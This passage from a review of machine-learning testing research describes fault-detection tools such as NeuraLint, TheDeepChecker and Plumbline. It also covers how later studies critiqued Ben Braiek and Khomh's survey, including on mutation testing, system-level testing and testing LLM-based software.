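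NeuraLint, which Nikanjam, Ben Braiek and colleagues describe in *Automatic Fault Detection for Deep Learning Programs Using Graph Transformations* (2021), finds faults without running the training code. It represents a program as a graph of its layers, loss function, optimizer and data, and applies 23 rules to the graph. The paper's opening example is a program from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow that distinguishes oranges from apples. NeuraLint flags a clear mistake in it, a loss function that doesn't suit the output layer. It also flags the program's filters, small grids of weights that slide over a picture, because they shrink from 11 × 11 to 5 × 5 to 3 × 3 in successive layers.

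NeuraLint found 64 faults and "design inefficiencies" in 34 real programs. Overall, all of its warnings were justified (100% precision), and it found 70.5% of the known problems (its recall). But a design inefficiency is not necessarily an error. AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet image-recognition contest, used filters of the same three sizes.

### TheDeepChecker

TheDeepChecker combines most of these ideas. Ben Braiek and Khomh described it in a 2022 preprint, followed by a journal version in 2023. It covers feedforward networks, in which information flows only from input to output. The table gives examples of its checks.

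| Stage | What should be true | Mistake it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Doubling the batch does not double the loss | Adding losses instead of averaging them |
| Before training | Each example's loss depends only on that example | Calculating along the wrong dimension |
| Before training | The network can memorize one batch | A serious fault in the code or settings |
| During training on one batch | The loss and the accuracy move together | An error in either formula |
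| During training on one batch | Most neurons in a layer are active | Badly chosen initial weights or too large a step |
| After that, on the full data | The first loss of each pass through the data improves | Shuffling the inputs without their labels |
| After that, on the full data | The network behaves similarly in training and in use | Faulty regularization |

Training is random, so a single bad reading may be due to chance. TheDeepChecker therefore stores the last ten states of the network by default. It reports a dead layer only if more than half of the layer's neurons have stayed at or near zero for almost all of that period.

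To evaluate it, Ben Braiek and Khomh started with three working networks. One predicted the fuel efficiency of cars, one classified handwritten digits and one classified small color photographs. They planted faults one at a time, basing them on mistakes developers had reported. They report a precision of 90% and a recall of 96.4% for coding bugs, and 77% and 83.3% for poor settings, such as an unsuitable step size.

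The recall for coding bugs is inflated, because it seems to count general warnings, such as "the loss is falling slowly", as detections. A check that pointed to the actual fault fired in 23 of the 26 programs, or 88%.

One of these programs, a digit classifier, applied softmax along the wrong dimension in its faulty version. Softmax turns a network's raw scores for each class into probabilities, and the fault made each picture's probabilities depend on the other pictures. The faulty version still scored 99.45%, slightly above the correct version's 99.35%, so its score would not have revealed the problem. TheDeepChecker found the fault before training by detecting that dependence.

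Ben Braiek and Khomh compared their tool, TheDeepChecker, with Amazon SageMaker Debugger, a commercial service that applies built-in rules to data saved during training. On 20 real faulty programs from Stack Overflow and GitHub, TheDeepChecker raised a warning related to the known fault in 15 and Amazon's service in 12, a small difference. TheDeepChecker also raised more warnings per program, and nobody could tell how many were false, because a real program may contain faults its developers never found.

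Amazon's service had no rule for one of the planted faults, inputs shuffled without their labels, and two of its rules fired even on the correct photograph classifier. But with four rules active it slowed each training step by no more than 13%, while TheDeepChecker made a step take about ten times as long. That slowdown matters less than it seems, because TheDeepChecker does its closest monitoring on a single batch, a stage that took 21 seconds for the digit classifier and 83 seconds for the photograph classifier.

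Two professional engineers then used TheDeepChecker to repair the ten Stack Overflow programs. In several, the loss had grown out of control, and people on the site had advised reducing the step size, in one case from 0.5 to 0.0005, or changing the optimizer. The tool led both engineers to a more basic cause, which was that nobody had rescaled the inputs. In another program, where the original advice was to reduce the step size, both engineers increased it after fixing the inputs.

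The engineers using the tool failed to repair two programs in which the loss occasionally became "not a number". This fault appears only for certain values, so a tool that monitors an ordinary run may never detect it. Ben Braiek and Khomh recommend fuzzing instead. The study had no comparison group of engineers working without the tool, so it doesn't show how much of the success was due to the tool.

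### Later tools

Ben Braiek and Khomh chose their rules and thresholds by hand, from textbooks and experts' advice. TrainCheck, presented by Jiang and colleagues in 2025, infers its conditions automatically and checks them while a model trains. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (2026) describes TrainCheck this way, then examines a deeper layer of the software, the compilers that translate a network's operations into fast machine code. When they built TFCheck, Ben Braiek and Khomh had assumed that the routines underneath a training program were correct.

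Large models have made this assumption riskier, because engineers split their training across many processors. *TTrace* (2025) describes a faulty program that splits training this way, whose loss and gradient size stayed close to a correct program's for many steps. Rules about the shape of the loss curve would probably miss the fault. TTrace instead compares the two programs' intermediate values, with a tolerance based on a mathematical limit on rounding error.

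Amazon now uses a similar comparison in production. Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Plumbline*, run the same training step in the code under test and in an independent, more precise implementation. They compute the relative error between the two gradients for each part of the model, much as in a gradient check. A part fails if its error is more than four times the measured noise. For example, if ordinary variation between runs is 0.01 and the noise from lower precision is smaller, the limit is 0.04. Where a tolerance might hide a fault, Plumbline adds that fault to a copy of the input and confirms that the check catches it. This applies mutation testing to the checks themselves.

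In September and October 2026, Plumbline found 61 problems across three training frameworks and five language models. Thirty-two were silent, meaning training continued without an error. These problems are stronger evidence than planted faults because engineers were about to use this software. But the method needs a trustworthy second implementation as a reference. If the framework shares code with the reference, the comparison can't detect bugs in that code.

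Simpler checks remain in use as well. *torchtest2* (2026) offers sanity checks for models built with the library PyTorch through a single call.

In *DeepFix*, Seydou and Sharma (2026) work on explaining the warnings. DeepFix first runs up to 80 checks from Deepchecks, a different tool from TheDeepChecker. Language models then interpret the results, rank the problems and suggest repairs. In a project to measure food waste from photographs, DeepFix reported that 75% of the labels in the test set did not occur in the training set. Its checks examine data and model behavior, so it would not replace a gradient check. Seydou and Sharma have tried it in one industrial project and are still planning a large study, so it has no detection rates to compare with TheDeepChecker's.

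The detection rates for TFCheck, NeuraLint and TheDeepChecker all come from the tools' own developers. In 2025, Humbatova and colleagues published *An Empirical Study of Fault Localisation Techniques for Deep Neural Networks*, an outside study of tools that locate faults in neural networks.

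## How other researchers used and criticized the survey, 2019 to 2026

Most researchers who cite the survey use it as an overview of the field. Some also question how much of the field it covers, or whether its categories make clear what a test examines.

### Rival claims to be comprehensive

Ben Braiek and Khomh wrote that their preprint was, to the best of their knowledge, "the most comprehensive study of testing practices for ML programs". A year later, Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019) described it as a review of 39 papers on defects in data and models, and wrote that no comprehensive survey yet existed. Their own survey, *Machine Learning Testing*, covers 144 papers.

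The figure of 39 is too high because it is the number of entries in the preprint's whole reference list. Eight entries, including McKeeman's paper on testing compilers, are about ordinary software, and one is a product page for IBM's optimization software. Three more describe the effects of dirty data or the cost of maintaining ML systems. That leaves at most 27 papers on ways to test or attack ML programs.

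According to Zhang and colleagues, researchers had published 118 papers on testing machine learning by the end of 2018, 71 of them that year. *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* was therefore incomplete when it appeared, although much of what it missed was only months old. It may still have been the largest review of its kind. Riccio, Jahangirova and colleagues (2020), in *Testing machine learning based systems*, list three other reviews from 2018 that covered 101, 178 and 223 papers, but those deal more broadly with software quality, safety or security.

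The two surveys also organize the field differently. Ben Braiek and Khomh sort techniques by whether they examine data, trained models or training code. Zhang and colleagues ask three separate questions about each paper:

| Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| What property does the test check? | Correctness, robustness, fairness, privacy, efficiency |
| Where might the bug be? | The data, the learning program, the library underneath it |
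| How does the work help testers? | It generates inputs, supplies an oracle, judges whether a set of tests is adequate, or helps with repairs |

A tester might change only the applicant's gender in a loan application and check that the model's decision stays the same. The survey's scheme classifies this as a metamorphic test, alongside tests for coding mistakes, where an engineer looking for fairness tests would not find it. Zhang and colleagues can list it under both fairness and oracles.

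Zhang and colleagues' scheme also covers faults in libraries. Ben Braiek and Khomh name third-party libraries as a possible source of defects but have no category for testing them. Zhang and colleagues also include *online testing*, which examines a model after release. Tests on past data can't reveal lost data, slow responses, or whether people click on what the model recommends.

The research itself has gaps that a better scheme could not fill. About 120 of the 144 papers test supervised learning, in which a model learns from labeled examples, and only one tests reinforcement learning.

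### How the authors chose their papers

Sherin, Khan and Iqbal do not mention the survey among related work in *A Systematic Mapping Study on Testing of Machine Learning Programs* (2019). They write that no study had yet summarized machine learning testing techniques for new researchers and practitioners, although Ben Braiek and Khomh had set out to do this. They may have omitted the survey because their search ended in January 2019, a month after the preprint appeared.

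Sherin and colleagues' criticism of other surveys also applies to this one. They argue that surveys without a defined search strategy often suffer from selection bias, and that nobody can repeat them. In a systematic mapping study, researchers state where they searched and their rules for keeping or rejecting papers. Ben Braiek and Khomh name no databases, search terms or criteria in the preprint, so nobody could repeat their selection.

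Selection bias is harder to establish because it requires evidence that the missing papers differ from the included ones. Panichella and Liem's *What Are We Really Testing in Mutation Testing for Machine Learning?* (2021) describes two sets of artificial faults for neural networks, DeepMutation and MuNN, which researchers proposed in parallel in 2018. The survey covers only DeepMutation, but this is a small loss because the two overlap. The selection does lean toward tests of single models, which leaves a bigger gap in the testing of whole systems. Riccio and colleagues' collection includes tests of an automatic parking system from 2004 and of driver-assistance systems from 2016 and 2018, none of which appear in the preprint's reference list.

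A search protocol doesn't guarantee completeness either. Sherin and colleagues started with 1,654 papers and kept 37. Riccio and colleagues, who collected papers at almost the same time, started with 1,175 and ended with 70, including 23 they found by following references. Protocols also leave room for judgment. Sherin and colleagues found 18 of their candidate papers on the web pages of "prominent researchers", which required deciding who counted as prominent.

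The missing protocol matters little to an engineer choosing a method. Ben Braiek and Khomh made no claims about how common each method was, and its absence would matter much more if they had.

### A wrong answer is not always a failure

Riccio and colleagues note that, like Ben Braiek and Khomh, they outline the main features of each technique. They object that the survey covers only isolated models, while people use models as parts of larger systems. In a self-driving car, for example, other software uses the model's output to determine what the car should do. That software may compensate for a mistake by the model, or the mistake may lead to further mistakes and end in a crash.

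Suppose a model misses a pedestrian in 10% of camera frames, and the car brakes if the model detects someone in at least three of five consecutive frames. If the misses are independent, the car fails to brake about 0.9% of the time. But if the model misses people in dark coats, it will probably miss the same person in all five frames, and the car will not brake. The model's accuracy on single frames could be the same in both cases.

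The first example in the survey supports this objection. Ben Braiek and Khomh use the 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian to illustrate how hard it is to find faults in ML programs. According to the headline of the Guardian report they cite, the car detected the pedestrian but didn't swerve. If that is right, testing the model that detects pedestrians would not have revealed the problem.

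Ben Braiek and Khomh were not unusual in this. Of the papers that Riccio and colleagues reviewed, 63% address model testing, and only one addresses *integration testing*, which checks whether components work together.

Riccio and colleagues also ask whether test inputs are realistic. Ben Braiek and Khomh had raised this doubt about adversarial examples, but it applies to other methods too. Shifting a picture to create a metamorphic test can leave a black band along one edge, which a car's camera would never produce. A handwritten 7 that already resembles a 1 may look like a 1 to most people after a slight change, so a model that reads it as a 1 would be right even though the test counts an error. Riccio and colleagues suggest asking people whether altered inputs still look real and match their original labels.

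Unrealistic test inputs can do harm if engineers also train the model on them. Ben Braiek and Khomh present this kind of retraining as a benefit of DeepXplore because it can make the model more robust, but Riccio and colleagues warn that it may make the model worse on ordinary inputs. Retraining is also the wrong repair if the fault has another cause, such as a network design that doesn't suit the task.

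### What mutation testing tests

Panichella and Liem cite the survey, along with the one by Zhang and colleagues, as an extensive account of how researchers have adapted software testing to ML. They argue that these researchers are often unclear about what they are testing, and use mutation testing as their example.

In ordinary mutation testing, the tester changes the program and keeps the tests the same. To apply this to ML, one has to decide what counts as the program and what counts as the tests. Panichella and Liem compare training to *test-driven development*, in which programmers write the tests first and then revise the program until it passes them. In their comparison, the training algorithm corresponds to the programmer, the trained model to the program, and the labeled training examples to the tests.

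DeepMutation can plant a fault by changing labels in the training data. Panichella and Liem object that this changes the tests and not the program, so it isn't mutation testing. Their comparison gives a different verdict for each kind of planted fault:

| Planted fault | What it changes | Is it mutation testing? |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong label in the training data | The tests | No |
| A layer removed before training | Code that could count as the program or as its specification | Unclear |
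| Altered weights in a trained network | The program | Yes |

Their verdict on labels is open to dispute. Suppose someone changes the three-room job in the decorator's records from 7 days to 2, so that training gives w = 1 instead of about 2.07. The test set contains one job, with two rooms and a recorded time of 4 days, and the test allows an error of half a day. The original model predicts about 4.1 days and passes, while the altered one predicts 2 days and fails, so the unchanged test job detects the fault. This looks like mutation testing if the training records count as material for building the program, which is how Ben Braiek and Khomh describe them when they say that ML infers its rules from data.

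Panichella and Liem are more convincing when they ask researchers to state what they alter and what they assess. The survey lists DeepMutation under tests of training code, but DeepMutation assesses the test set, whatever it alters. None of the survey's three categories covers this. In Zhang and colleagues' scheme, it fits under judging whether a set of tests is adequate.

Panichella and Liem also point out that some faults planted in trained networks could hardly occur by accident, because a training library will not suddenly duplicate a layer. Riccio and colleagues add that retraining alone can lower a model's accuracy, so a test set might appear to detect a fault when the original program would also have failed if retrained. They recommend training both the original and the faulty program several times and comparing the results statistically.

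Panichella and Liem also question the survey's preference for white-box tests, because engineers usually replace a trained model with a new one instead of editing its neurons. Black-box tests still work on the replacement, so they may be the more sensible choice.

### What developers test

*An empirical study of testing machine learning in the wild* (Openja, Khomh and colleagues, 2024), published in *ACM Transactions on Software Engineering and Methodology*, examined whether developers use the surveyed techniques. It cites the survey for its description of the sources of faults and the techniques for finding them. Like the survey, it divides what is tested into data, models and code.

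Openja and colleagues began with 29,972 projects on GitHub and kept the 500 with the most stars. They removed general-purpose libraries, projects without a model, and projects with little history or few tests, which left 138. They then kept only the 11 with tests in Python or C/C++, including the driving platform Apollo and the speech recognizer DeepSpeech. This last step removed 127 projects, which is surprising because the paper calls these the main languages for such software.

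They drew a random sample of 1,588 test cases from these projects. Six people read the test code, described what each test did, and then grouped the descriptions into categories they had not fixed in advance. They found 15 major categories of testing strategy and 17 properties that developers test.

Two of the most common strategies were *negative testing*, which checks that bad input produces the right error, and *oracle approximation*, which accepts an answer close enough to a known one. For example, one test transforms a short list of numbers and checks that the result matches 10, 0, 30, 30, 30 to a set number of decimal places. Neither strategy is among the six kinds of test that Ben Braiek and Khomh list for training code. Developers seem to avoid much of the oracle problem by testing small pieces of code whose correct output they know.

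Openja and colleagues classify 69% of the strategies as *grey-box*, where the tester uses some knowledge of the code's internals, 23% as white-box and 16% as black-box. (The shares total more than 100% because one test can use several strategies.) The survey recommends white-box tests, but it uses the term for looking at a network's neurons, while Openja and colleagues mostly use it for looking at ordinary code, so their figures don't contradict the recommendation.

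Developers often tested correctness and consistency, but tested other properties much less. Tests of bias and fairness reached 6% in recommendation systems and 3.9% in computer vision. Tests of security and privacy reached 2% in computer vision and less in the other kinds of project where they appeared.

Openja and colleagues looked only at files with "test" at the start or end of their names, in a few popular projects, so their study can't show that developers ignore the techniques in the survey. For example, if an engineer checks a gradient by hand and then deletes the code, the check won't appear in any test file. In *Understanding Machine Learning Testing in Practice*, Cannavale, Pontillo and colleagues also describe the evidence on whether developers adopt these techniques as limited.

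### Testing language models

*Challenges in Testing Large Language Model Based Software* (Dobslaw, Feldt and colleagues, 2025) cites the journal version of the survey for the claims that testing ML requires a "paradigm shift" and that methods for monitoring models after release remain underdeveloped. The first claim is close to the preprint's argument, but the preprint offers little support for the second because it discusses monitoring only during training.

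Dobslaw and colleagues object that existing work does not treat variation as a central concern. In the survey, randomness is mainly a problem during training. A trained image classifier normally gives the same answer for the same picture, but a language model may answer the same question differently each time, even with settings meant to prevent this.

They therefore distinguish an *atomic oracle*, which judges one run, from an *aggregated oracle*, which combines the verdicts on several. Suppose a program must always return data in a certain format but fails 5% of the time. A single run misses this fault 95% of the time. If the tester runs the program 50 times and rejects it after any failure, the chance of missing the fault falls to about 8%. For a looser requirement, such as politeness, it may be enough for most answers to pass.

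None of the three open-source testing tools they examined (Promptfoo, DeepEval and Giskard) combined repeated runs of the same input in this way. Giskard does use metamorphic testing to check that small changes in wording or punctuation do not greatly change the output.

The survey's classification fits software built on another company's language model less well. The company building the software may never see the model's training data, training code or internal values, in which case it can only run black-box tests. Its own mistakes are more likely to be in the prompt, the written instructions it gives the model. The survey has no category for the prompt, which Dobslaw and colleagues treat as both an input and a part of the program.

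Tests of language models also depend on *evaluation harnesses*, programs that run a model on a set of tasks and calculate its score. In *Towards Evaluation Engineering*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 57 harnesses for language models and other ML systems and found that only 22.8% measured the uncertainty of their scores. They also classified 16,560 user-reported problems and requests, and attributed 8.3% to scoring errors. Such an error may shift a score slightly without stopping the program, so an engineer could mistake a fault in the harness for a change in the model.
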